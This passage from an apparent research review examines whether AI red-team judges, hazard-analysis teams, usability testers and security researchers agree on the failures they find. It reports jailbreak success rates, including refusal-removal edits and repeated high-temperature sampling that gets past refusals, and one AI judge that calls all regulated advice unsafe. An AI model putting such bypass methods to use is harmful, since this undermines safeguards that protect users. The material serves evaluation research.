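Changing the cutoff cannot always resolve a disagreement. Jafari and colleagues' strict psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of answers the same score for stating limits, so any cutoff would fail either nearly all of them or very few. The effect of changing the cutoff also depends on how a judge uses the scale. With one of Wan and colleagues' AI judges, which scored from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 per cent with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 counted. With another judge, which scored from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent because most of its scores were near one end of the scale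 or the other.

### AI judges

AI judges can agree closely with people when both use the same detailed form. In Bentley and colleagues' study, alpha was 0.81 between an AI judge and the clinicians' majority rating, and 0.78 among four AI judges. Each judge's ratings were also consistent over five runs, with an alpha of at least 0.92. But the judges missed 15 to 23 per cent of the ratings that the clinicians' majority put in the most harmful category. Agreement was weaker in *MHSafeEval* (2026), where an AI judge and two experts rated 100 counselling dialogues. The judge agreed with the experts 78 to 87 per cent of the time, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

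Agreement also depends on the topic. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six AI models whether responses were safe. Alpha was 0.60 for violence and other obvious harms. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was −0.04, even though the judges gave the same answer 74 per cent of the time. Most judges called nearly all of this advice safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of it unsafe on the grounds that an AI should not give such advice at all. That looks like a difference in standards. An inconsistency in Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings looks more like an error. It rated an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings that were also missing from the English.

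Judges can also agree on most responses but disagree about the failures. Wan and colleagues' eight judges were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses (89 per cent), nearly all of which they considered harmless. But they disagreed on 39 of the 48 responses that the human annotator counted as successful attacks.

These splits could change a developer's conclusion about which model is safer:

| Judge | Success rate on Llama-2 | Success rate on Llama-3 |
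|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful responses, missed many of Llama-3's fake news stories and reviews, which made Llama-3 look safer. OpenAI's tool made it look more dangerous by flagging its refusals. Only the difference between models from OpenAI's tool remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point but may be wrong. Large differences are safer to rely on. For example, all eight judges found that editing a model to stop it refusing was more successful than adding a string of odd characters to the request, by 58 to 91 percentage points.

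Changing the judge can have a much larger effect when an attack uses the judge's feedback. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) asked three small AI models the same yes-or-no question about whether a response complied with a request. One attack's success rate was 6 per cent with Qwen as the judge and 88 per cent with Gemma. Each judge guided its own run of the attack, so the judges rated different responses and the gap is not purely a difference in judgement. A real automated red team that switched judges would face the same problem.

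Davis and colleagues reduced the gap by having a model read only the response and infer the request it would answer. The model then compares this inferred request with decoys to see whether it matches the original. Success rates for the same attack then ranged from 36 to 48 per cent, but the method missed many responses that complied, so judges can agree more and still undercount failures.

AI judges can also agree with one another and be wrong. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs that an AI judge had flagged as harmful, and they considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced sample of these outputs, four other AI judges were right little more than half the time, and on some kinds of request they were almost unanimous but wrong. This was a hard test, because the sample left out the obvious refusals that most judges get right. Still, such errors can inflate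 the success rate of an attack that tries thousands of variations until a judge flags an output as harmful. In a comparison of attacks, one of this kind had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that depends not only on the system under test but also on three choices: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals (which harmful requests attackers make, and how often), and the conditions, such as the target's settings and what the attacker knows. Two teams' rates can be meaningfully compared if the quantities they estimate are comparable and both teams measure them validly. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first requirement,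 however many patients took part.

Many published rates are hard to check against this standard. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model.

Attack success rates aren't comparable when one attack gets more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own attack and 31 per cent for a rival. The study's own attack got 392 responses to each harmful request, eight from each of 49 settings, and counted as a success if the most promising one was harmful. The rival attack got one response per request. A failure that occurs once in a hundred tries is almost certain to appear in 392 attempts.

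The average success rate for one attempt is not enough to calculate the rate for many attempts, or the reverse. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20 per cent whether a team tries once or 50 times. If every request instead has a 20 per cent chance on each attempt, the single-attempt rate is still about 20 per cent, but nearly all the requests will succeed at least once in 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they raised the temperature of two Llama 2 models. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20 per cent at most settings, while the rate for 49 attempts rose because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

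They also sent one of these models each of 160 requests 50 times, without any jailbreak and at a high temperature, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for a single attempt at the same requests, and 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The judges were not identical, and many of the requests were not really harmful, but the result suggests that simply repeating a request may achieve much of what a sophisticated attack does.

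Even when two teams mean the same thing by success, their judge may make different errors on different systems. The rate a team should expect to report is:

reported rate = (share of real failures caught × true rate) + (share of harmless outputs flagged × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, but whose reported failure rates are 46 and 60 per cent because of the judge's errors. The judge catches 76 per cent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless outputs. For the second system, it catches 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of harmless outputs. If neither system ever failed and the judge kept making errors at these rates, it would still report failure rates of 16 and 30 per cent.

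A team that knows both shares can calculate the true rate. For the first system, this is (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), or 50 per cent. To estimate the shares, people have to label a sample of outputs from each system, and preferably for each kind of attack. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite found that judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. The correction also depends on who labels the sample. If Jafari and colleagues' strict and lenient psychiatrists each labelled it, the same calculation could give two different "true" rates.

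## Do separate hazard-analysis teams find the same hazards?

Engineers and hospital staff often use hazard analysis to look for failures before they happen, working through a plant or a treatment on paper and asking what could fail at each point. Researchers have several times given the same analysis to two or more teams. These teams had far more to guide their search than most AI red teams do, which makes the comparisons useful here. In one study at two English hospitals, two teams had the same instructions, but only about a fifth of the failures they identified were found by both. In a European exercise on an ammonia store, however, all seven teams found the most important accidents.

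### How a HAZOP and an FMEA work

A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) starts from detailed engineering drawings of a plant. According to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, the British chemical company ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963, and the first guide followed in 1977. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, describes the classical form, in which people from several disciplines work under an independent leader skilled in the method.

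Suppose such a team is studying the pipe through which a road tanker fills an ammonia tank. The team first states the design intent, meaning what this part of the plant should do. Here, ammonia should flow from the tanker into the tank because the pressure is higher in the tanker. The leader then pairs a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", with a property, such as flow or temperature, to describe a deviation from the intent. For "reverse flow", the team asks what could push ammonia back into the tanker, what would happen next, and whether a valve or alarm already prevents it. If the protection looks too weak, the team recommends a change or a further check. The team repeats this for each guide word, then moves to the next section of the plant.

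The same accident often comes up under several guide words, so a team that overlooks it once may catch it later. Rushton and colleagues add that this repetition can bore people, who then suggest fewer causes. The method also depends on a full statement of the design intent. The consultancy Primatech warns that teams often just pick properties from a checklist, and probably miss some accidents as a result.

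An FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis) follows the steps of a process instead of the parts of a plant. The team draws a flowchart, lists the ways each step can fail, and notes the causes and effects. It usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability, and for how hard it would be to notice. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, which the team uses to decide what to fix first. Like most such methods, both methods usually produce a list or database of hazards, sometimes called the hazard log (Caseley, Guerra and Froom, 2006).

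AI red teams usually have no equivalent of a drawing that divides a plant into pipes and valves. Their testers also often choose the next message based on the last reply, so two teams may never examine the same part of a chatbot. But a red team has a transcript of each failure, while hazard analysts usually only imagine the hazards they list. Some of those hazards may describe things that would never happen, so two lists could differ even if both teams had found every real hazard.

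Hazard analysts also follow their procedures less closely than the guides suggest. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators, and a large majority had changed the standard HAZOP guidelines in ways unique to the company. Some recorded an entry for every guide word, while others recorded only the problems that required action. If one team keeps full records and another keeps short ones, a hazard the second team discussed and considered well protected against will look like one it missed.

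### Parallel analyses and identical plants

An early test, Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, compared independent analyses of the same object. The analysts used either HAZOP or work safety analysis, a method for finding accident risks in people's jobs. Suokas distinguished hazards from deviations, in which the work departs from its normal course, and from determining factors, the more lasting conditions behind an accident. The distinction matters because two analysts may both list a crushed hand but would prevent it differently if one blames a missing guard and the other a rushed schedule.

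Suokas also compared the analyses with what other methods had found and with actual accidents. To judge how much the differences mattered, he counted the remedies that each method implied, along with accidents and days of absence. The analyses produced a lot of useful information but had obvious gaps in identifying what contributes to accidents. Suokas attributed the omissions partly to how people search with these methods, which is more by rules of thumb than by an algorithm. Guide words give everyone the same prompts, but the answers still depend on what the participants know and happen to think of.

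In the chemical industry, companies sometimes run the same process at several sites, each with its own hazard analysis. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared HAZOPs for two such processes and found that a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's analysis as in every site's. If there were between three and five sites and all hazards were equally easy to spot, this result would mean that each team had roughly a 60 per cent chance of finding any particular hazard, and that any-two agreement was about 45 per cent. Some hazards are surely much easier to spot than others, so these figures are only a rough guide.

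The sites may also have differed in ways their drawings did not show. *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, a guide to updating old HAZOPs, argues that equipment stops being identical once installed, because each site operates it differently. So if only one site listed a hazard, the others may have overlooked it or may not have had it. Schmidt and Herbig also list differences in method and in how teams judged likelihood and consequences. They say people commonly mistake HAZOPs for objective, and think the main virtue of a HAZOP is discipline and a written record of what the team thought.

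### Two hospital teams and one treatment

In *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) kept more conditions the same. Two groups of staff from one English hospital trust analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics given through a vein. Each group had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, and none of them had taken part in an FMEA before. Both groups received the same introduction, scoring scales, and start and end points, and each met four times for 90 minutes. The same two facilitators ran both groups' meetings, which may have made the groups' lists more alike.

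The groups drew similar flowcharts. One had 8 main steps and 23 smaller ones, and the other had 10 and 29. Some of the differences probably came from who was in each group. The first group included a laboratory manager and gave laboratory analysis its own step, while the second had four pharmacists and included a pharmacy review twice.

The two groups agreed much less once they began to list failures. Each listed 50, and only 17 were common to both. Any-two agreement was therefore 17 out of 83 distinct failures, or about 20 per cent. Positive specific agreement was 34 per cent, which means each group found about a third of what the other found. Shebl compares the 17 shared failures with the combined total of 100, but two identical lists would score only 50 per cent on that scale.

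Some of the 17 matches were generous. Shebl matched a failure to check laboratory cultures before treatment, listed by one group, with a failure to send a sample, listed by the other. She also matched being unable to find a doctor to write the prescription with three entries about doctors failing to write it. Without these two matches, any-two agreement would be about 18 per cent.

The groups also scored the shared failures very differently:

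| Shared failure | Group 1's risk priority number | Group 2's risk priority number |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has no tube in the vein for the drug | 16 | 240 |
| Wrong patient gets the drug | 12 | 168 |
| Drug given at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| Wrong dose prescribed | 80 | 160 |
| Doctor does not check the test results | 168 | 280 |
| Nobody writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |

The two groups gave none of the 17 shared failures the same risk priority number, and Group 2's number was higher for 16 of them. The numbers add up to 1,165 for Group 1 and 4,518 for Group 2. Smaller disagreements could produce this gap, because FMEA multiplies the scores from three scales. If one group's scores are about 57 per cent higher on each scale, say 5.5 instead of 3.5, its risk priority numbers will be nearly four times as high.

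The groups ranked the failures in only partly the same order, whereas the order would have been the same if one group were simply harsher. Spearman's correlation between their rankings of the 17 failures is about 0.40, which could easily be chance. Excluding the doubtful match about finding a doctor raises it to about 0.56, so even the agreement on priorities depends on how the failures were matched.

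Westgard (2012) reports in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* that the two groups did not agree on the five most serious failures on their full lists. They shared only 10 causes, from lists of 21 and 32, and 9 recommendations, from lists of 26 and 39. Group 1's risk scores totaled 1,165 and Group 2's totaled 4,518. Westgard takes this to mean that Group 2 considered the whole process nearly four times as risky, but the totals cover only the failures both groups listed.

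With more time, the groups might have produced more similar lists. Westgard quotes an estimate that a typical FMEA in health care takes 96 hours of staff time, whereas each of these groups spent 42. Still, quick FMEAs by staff who are new to the method would probably differ about as much as these did.

### Failures that neither group listed

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two groups' combined list of about 80 distinct failures with three years of incidents that staff in the same hospitals had reported. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that at least one group had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

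Those last two incidents again show how much the count depends on what qualifies as a match. Group 1 had listed giving the drug by the wrong route, but not prescribing it that way. If that entry counts, the groups covered 15 of the 22 incidents instead of 13. The original figure of 59 per cent is also imprecise, because with so few incidents the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 79 per cent.

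Neither group listed omitted doses, which is harder to explain away. The ground rules told both groups to list failures they encountered in their daily work, and nurses and pharmacists must have encountered missed doses. Comparing the two lists would have shown no disagreement on this point. One of the three outside consultants who reviewed the results noticed that other failures were missing too, including failure to check for allergies and failure to record the patient's weight and age.

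The groups also expected worse outcomes than the incident reports described. All the reported incidents had caused no harm or only minor harm, while most of the corresponding FMEA severity scores were between 5 and 7 out of 10. The groups were not necessarily wrong, because a report describes what happened to one patient, whereas they may have been thinking of the worst that could happen. Staff also report only what they notice and have time to write up, so the database is not a complete list of failures either.

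Shebl and colleagues have a more basic objection to the risk priority number. A severity score of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying such scores has no clear meaning. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point takes the first to 256 but the second only to 216. A one-point disagreement can therefore move a failure into or out of the top five, depending on its other two scores.

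Similar gaps appeared in industry. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a database. They judged that HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified 55 per cent of the causes overall, but 66 per cent of physical causes, 49 per cent of human ones and 33 per cent of those involving management and information. These figures are judgements about what the methods would have found, and real teams might do better or worse. They do suggest that teams using the same method could share a weakness, especially for failures that begin with people or organisations.

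### Two methods in one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two teams that used different methods. Both teams analysed a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team of five used a version of FMEA adapted for health care. The other used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a leader asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The teams had the same mix of professions, the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. They met on the same day but had no contact with each other.

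The FMEA team listed 72 risks and the SWIFT team 61. Two of the researchers independently judged which risks matched, and at first they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48). Both wanted a category for partial matches, so they added one and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Of the SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match, 11 a partial match and 33 no match. Of the FMEA risks, 16 had a full match, 14 a partial match and 42 no match.

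Positive specific agreement is about 25 per cent if only full matches count, 44 per cent if partial matches count fully, and 34 per cent if partial matches get half credit. The 34 per cent figure is the same as for Shebl's two hospital groups, but this is partly a coincidence, since the FMEA team in the clinic had six hours (including lunch) and the SWIFT team only two. Potts and colleagues could not separate the effects of the people, the method and the time, because all three differed between the teams. A proper test would need several teams for each method, all given the same amount of time.

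Agreement also varied greatly from one part of the clinic's work to another:

| Step | SWIFT risks with a full match | FMEA risks with a full match |
|---|---|---|
| Get the list of patients | 3 of 16 | 2 of 8 |
| Invite the patient | 1 of 7 | 2 of 12 |
| Schedule the appointment | 0 of 5 | 0 of 13 |
| Get the recent medical history | 6 of 13 | 5 of 14 |
| Measure how fast the blood clots | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
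| Decide the dose and the next appointment | 1 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| End the appointment | 2 of 5 | 2 of 12 |

The teams agreed most on the blood test, perhaps because a short technical procedure has few obvious ways to fail. They had no full matches on scheduling, which involves patients, staff and computer records. Each row contains so few risks that some of the variation between rows will be due to chance, but an average for the whole clinic would hide that variation.

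Both teams also missed problems that earlier work had identified. Investigations of past incidents had identified poor communication between the clinic and other services, especially family doctors, as a major danger, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither team mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles. The diagram they worked from covered only tasks under the clinic's direct control, so it had no step where communication with a family doctor could fail. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment but set the subject aside because it did not fit the structure.

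Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. A red team that works from the developer's list of features could easily be overconfident in the same way.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

The largest comparisons come from European exercises on chemical plants. In the first, from 1988 to 1990, eleven teams from several countries reached very different results. The organisers could not trace what caused the differences in enough detail, which was the main reason for a second exercise, from 1998 to 2001 (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*). In the second, seven teams from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and a government regulator analysed a real ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline.

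In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), all the teams had the same documents, could visit the site once, and saw the answers to one another's questions. They chose their own methods, which included HAZOP, SWIFT, checklists and diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. The paper reports that the teams' accident scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team identified the most important events.

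The teams then estimated how often eleven accidents would happen. Six teams gave numbers, which sometimes differed enormously. For a broken connection between a truck and its unloading arm, the highest estimate was about once in 270 years and the lowest about once in 6.7 million years. Some of the gaps arose because the teams had made different assumptions about the plant. For one pipe, for example, one team analysed 10 metres and others 800 or 900. The organisers therefore gave every team the same pipe lengths, number of deliveries and hours of use, and the teams calculated again.

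| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about pipes had therefore been about what the teams were analysing. The disagreement about the truck's unloading arm hardly changed, mainly because of one team. That team split the accident into four possible causes, found data for only one and guessed the rest, and the guesses made up most of its estimate. The other teams' estimates differ by a factor of 40. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the arm as the only exception to a general improvement, but the estimates for the truck's tank moved much further apart.

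A team's own margin of error may be a poor guide to how much its estimate differs from other teams' estimates. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an early exercise on the reliability of technical systems in which individual teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

The six teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. At first, all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last, and four ranked the ship's unloading arm first. After they adopted the common assumptions, all six ranked the ship's arm first, while four still ranked the truck's tank last and the other two ranked the large refrigerated tank last. A developer who only needed to know where to start might reasonably rely on such a ranking, even though the numbers behind it were very uncertain.

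The seventh team's ranking was almost the reverse. It counted how many independent things had to go wrong before an accident could happen, instead of estimating frequencies. By that count, the truck's tank was among the most likely to fail and the ship's arm among the least likely. The count leaves out how strong each protection is, as Lauridsen and colleagues point out, so the other six teams' ranking is probably better. But those six agreed partly because they thought about risk in the same way. The organisers had also given them a common list of accidents to rank, which the two hospital groups did not have.

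Even with a common list, teams could take the same words to mean different accidents. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that its entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40 per cent of the roof gave way. Two teams that both report this event might therefore disagree about whether it would kill anyone living nearby.

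The teams' estimates of the consequences also varied widely. One team calculated that a lethal concentration of ammonia might reach 570 metres if one of the pressurised tanks ruptured in unfavourable weather, while another calculated 3,800 metres. Yet all the teams that calculated the overall risk to the public agreed that it was above the tolerable limit. The organisers had deliberately placed an invented population very close to the plant, so this was much easier to judge than a borderline case would be.

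### Do teams agree where it matters?

The ammonia exercise suggests that, to some extent, teams differ over details but find what matters. An ammonia store can poison its neighbours only if a tank, a pipe or a connection fails, and any specialist will check those. The hospital groups likewise agreed on the main steps of the treatment. The particular failures they listed were much more specific than "a pressurised tank ruptures", so lower agreement on those was to be expected.

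But the ammonia exercise cannot show that the teams found everything important, because they and the organisers could judge the importance only of accidents that somebody had thought of. There is also little evidence that teams agree better about serious failures in general. In the clinic, none of the 12 risks that the FMEA team rated most serious had a full match on the SWIFT list, though five had partial matches. Of the 30 less serious risks that the team also wanted to pursue, 8 had full matches. If seriousness made no difference, a difference this large would occur about one time in twenty, so this is only weak evidence that agreement was worse for serious risks.

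The teams may have differed even more in their priorities than in the hazards they found. The SWIFT team chose three risks as especially important. The FMEA team had listed two of them but rated neither as high risk. A clinic that acted only on its team's top priorities would have made quite different changes depending on which team it hired.

For most purposes, a chatbot probably resembles the clinic more than the ammonia store. It can fail in many small ways that depend on what people say to it, and nobody has a complete diagram of them. Red teams may agree more on a few harms that everyone knows to look for, such as instructions for making a weapon, provided they also use the same threshold for counting a failure.

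## Do usability and security testers find the same flaws?

Usability and security testers have more in common with AI red teams than hazard analysts do. They test a working product instead of a drawing, have no complete list of possible flaws, and report what they find in their own words. In a typical usability comparison, about a quarter of the problems found by either of two evaluators are found by both, and the share is higher when they watch the same recordings. Evidence from security is harder to interpret because most of it shows how often someone else happens to report a flaw before the vendor fixes it.

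### Four evaluators and four recordings

Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators separately analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Together they found 93 problems. Only 20 per cent were on all four lists, while 46 per cent were on just one. Usability researchers call this disagreement the evaluator effect. It was weaker for severe problems, of which 41 per cent were on all four lists and 22 per cent on just one.

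The evaluators also disagreed about which problems were severe. They chose their top tens from the combined list, so they could include problems they had missed. No problem was in all four top tens, but eleven were in more than one. Jacobsen and colleagues report that four of those eleven had originally been detected by only one or two evaluators. A developer who had hired one of the four evaluators at random would have had at most a 50% chance of hearing about any given one of those four problems.

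### Why some studies find more agreement than others

*The evaluator effect* (2003), Hertzum and Jacobsen's review of eleven studies, reports any-two agreement (the problems two evaluators both found, divided by all those either found) ranging from 5 to 65 per cent. The studies covered three methods. In thinking-aloud tests, evaluators watch users who say what they are thinking. In heuristic evaluation, experts inspect the screens, often with a list of design rules. In a cognitive walkthrough, evaluators go through a task step by step and ask whether a user would know what to do. No method consistently produced higher agreement than the others, and experienced evaluators disagreed too.

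Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute disagreement among usability evaluators to vague goals, procedures, and criteria. They argue that vague goals lead evaluators to set different tasks, vague procedures let first impressions dominate, and vague criteria let almost anything count as a problem. An instruction simply to make an AI behave badly, like one Feffer and colleagues found in their review of red-teaming exercises, is vague in all three ways.

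Sauro later collected 33 results, which range from 4 to 75 per cent with a median of 27. The median was 59 per cent when evaluators watched exactly the same users and 17 per cent for the other results in his table.

One reason for this gap is that different users run into different problems. If one user in ten gets stuck on a certain page, and two teams each test five users of their own, each team has a 41 per cent chance of seeing anyone get stuck. Even if both teams notice everything, they will both see the problem only 17 per cent of the time. Across many such problems, their any-two agreement will be about 26 per cent. If the same two teams watch the same five users, still noticing everything, they will always agree. Shared recordings remove differences in users and tasks, so any remaining disagreement comes from whether evaluators notice a problem and think it worth reporting.

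The 59 per cent figure now looks too high. Three of the nine results behind it came from a single paper, which had only two evaluators per product and five recordings in all. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues added two results of about 30 per cent in *Is What You See What You Get?* and say this lowered the average from 59 to 48 per cent, but this compares a median with a mean. On the figures they list, the median fell from 59 to 42 per cent and the mean from 52 to 48.

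They also describe the study behind Lewis and Sauro's example of four evaluators with an average agreement of 41 per cent. The evaluators watched 16 recordings of people looking for a flight on United Airlines' website and made 119 entries. The researchers merged duplicates and then dropped 23 entries that were suggestions or observations rather than problems, leaving 38. Each of the 23 was on only one evaluator's list, so dropping them was bound to raise agreement. Sauro and colleagues say agreement would have been about 36 per cent with those entries included, although their published counts give about 30.

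### Professional teams and one product

Rolf Molich, a usability specialist, began a series of Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE) in 1998, in which professionals independently evaluate the same product. In the first, four teams evaluated a calendar program. According to Sauro, only one problem was on all four lists. Two of the teams listed 100 distinct problems between them, and only two of those were on both teams' lists.

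In the fourth evaluation, described earlier, 17 teams tested a hotel's booking website. Of the 205 issues that only one team reported, 61 were serious or critical. When Musgrove matched the same reports more broadly, the share of findings that came from a single team fell from 60 to 37 per cent.

This supports critics who say that poor matching exaggerates the disagreement. In Musgrove's count, 16 of the 17 teams reported the same problem. But there was still little agreement on the worst problems. Lauesen and Musgrove found 49 problems that at least one team had classed as a task failure, and for 31 of them (63 per cent) only one team had done so. Other teams may have reported some of these problems as less serious. The organisers had also limited each team to 50 problems, and six teams reported exactly 50, so they may have noticed others they left out.

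Another objection is that Molich let the teams choose their own tasks and users, and often their own methods, so the lists might differ because the tests did. Sauro replies that this was part of Molich's point, since professionals do not agree on how to look for problems. Eight of the hotel teams relied on expert review and nine tested with users, but Lauesen and Musgrove found both groups about equally likely to detect any given problem. They think a team's creativity in coming up with situations a hotel guest might face strongly influenced what it reported.

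In the ninth evaluation, reported in *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014), 19 experienced professionals analysed recordings of people using the website of U-Haul, which rents out moving trucks. Nine of them watched five sessions that had a moderator, and the other ten watched five that didn't. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems that their group found. Differences in tasks or users can't explain this, because everyone in a group had seen the same sessions.

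| Comparison | Who took part | What they all saw | Average any-two agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First CUE study | 4 teams | The same program | 4% |
| Fourth CUE study, expert reviews | 8 teams | The same website | 10.5% |
| Fourth CUE study, user tests | 9 teams | The same website | 17% |
| Hertzum and colleagues | Groups of 9 and 10 people | The same 5 recordings per group | 31% and 30% |
| Sauro and colleagues | 4 people | The same 16 recordings | 41% |
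| Jacobsen and colleagues | 4 people | The same 4 recordings | 42% |

If all the U-Haul problems had been equally easy to notice, any-two agreement among people who each found a third of them would have been only about 20 per cent. It was about 30 per cent, which suggests that some problems were obvious to most people while others were easy to miss.

Participants again did better on serious problems, finding an average of 50 per cent of them in the moderated sessions and 40 per cent in the others. But Hertzum and colleagues counted a problem as serious if at least one participant had rated it serious or critical. This definition favours problems that many people found, because each person who reports a problem is another chance for it to get such a rating. The ratings also conflicted. Among problems that several people reported, 24 per cent in the moderated group and 30 per cent in the other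 were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

People probably disagree less about whether something is a problem at all. According to MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*, Molich has repeatedly said that most evaluators who miss an issue agree that it is a problem once somebody points it out. If so, many of the findings that only one team reported in these studies are real problems that the other teams overlooked.

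### How often does someone else report the same vulnerability?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider manipulate the computer running it. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) checked the records of four products to see how often at least two parties had independently reported the same vulnerability. They included only high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, except for OpenSSL, an encryption library, where they also included medium-severity ones.

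| Product | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Earlier estimates were lower. An analysis of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 found a rate of just under 8 per cent, and a 2013 study of Chrome found 4.6 per cent. A simulation by the bug-bounty company HackerOne and academic researchers gave 9 per cent for immature software and less than 1 per cent for software whose developers had already removed most of the easy flaws.

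Some of the variation comes from how long people have to file a second report. Once a vendor publishes a repair, people have little reason to report the flaw again. Someone affiliated with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that its repairs could arrive within seven days. Rediscovery will seem more common in a product with slow repairs, even if people find its flaws no more often.

Poor records can also hide duplicates. Two groups found Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one of them. With 57 vulnerabilities in the sample, each missing duplicate lowers the measured duplicate rate by nearly two percentage points. Even with complete records, a sample this small would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent.

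Other records contain too many duplicates. Herr and colleagues had to revise their first version because Chrome's database included duplicates that Google's testing software had filed automatically or that one person had filed twice. They still count a flaw as rediscovered when both Google's software and an outsider find it, even if they used the same kind of tool. That makes sense for estimating whether a criminal might find the flaw too, but it is weaker evidence about whether people searching in different ways would find the same flaws.

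The parties may not be independent either. Researchers follow each other's work, and when a colleague publishes several flaws in one component, they have good reason to look there next. Chrome's largest group of duplicates arrived within a week of the first report, and Herr and colleagues suggest that its open bug tracker may have drawn attention to similar flaws.

Security testers may be less likely to find the same flaw when it is severe, whereas usability evaluators are more likely to. Bugcrowd, which runs bug-bounty programmes, found that 16.9 per cent of its most severe vulnerabilities had duplicates, compared with 28.1 and 25.8 per cent in the next two tiers. A severe usability problem often stops a user in full view of the evaluator, but a severe vulnerability may be hard to find because developers have already removed the obvious ones. AI red teams could see either pattern. A chatbot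 that insults ordinary customers is easy to catch, while a dangerous behaviour that needs an elaborate setup may be found only once.

### Rediscovery is not overlap

The rediscovery rate also depends on how long researchers wait. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 programs that exploited vulnerabilities with no public fix. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues put the figure at under 1 per cent for 90 days or less, while CyberScoop, a security news site, reports 40 per cent after 14 years. These figures all describe the same collection, so a rediscovery rate means little without a time period.

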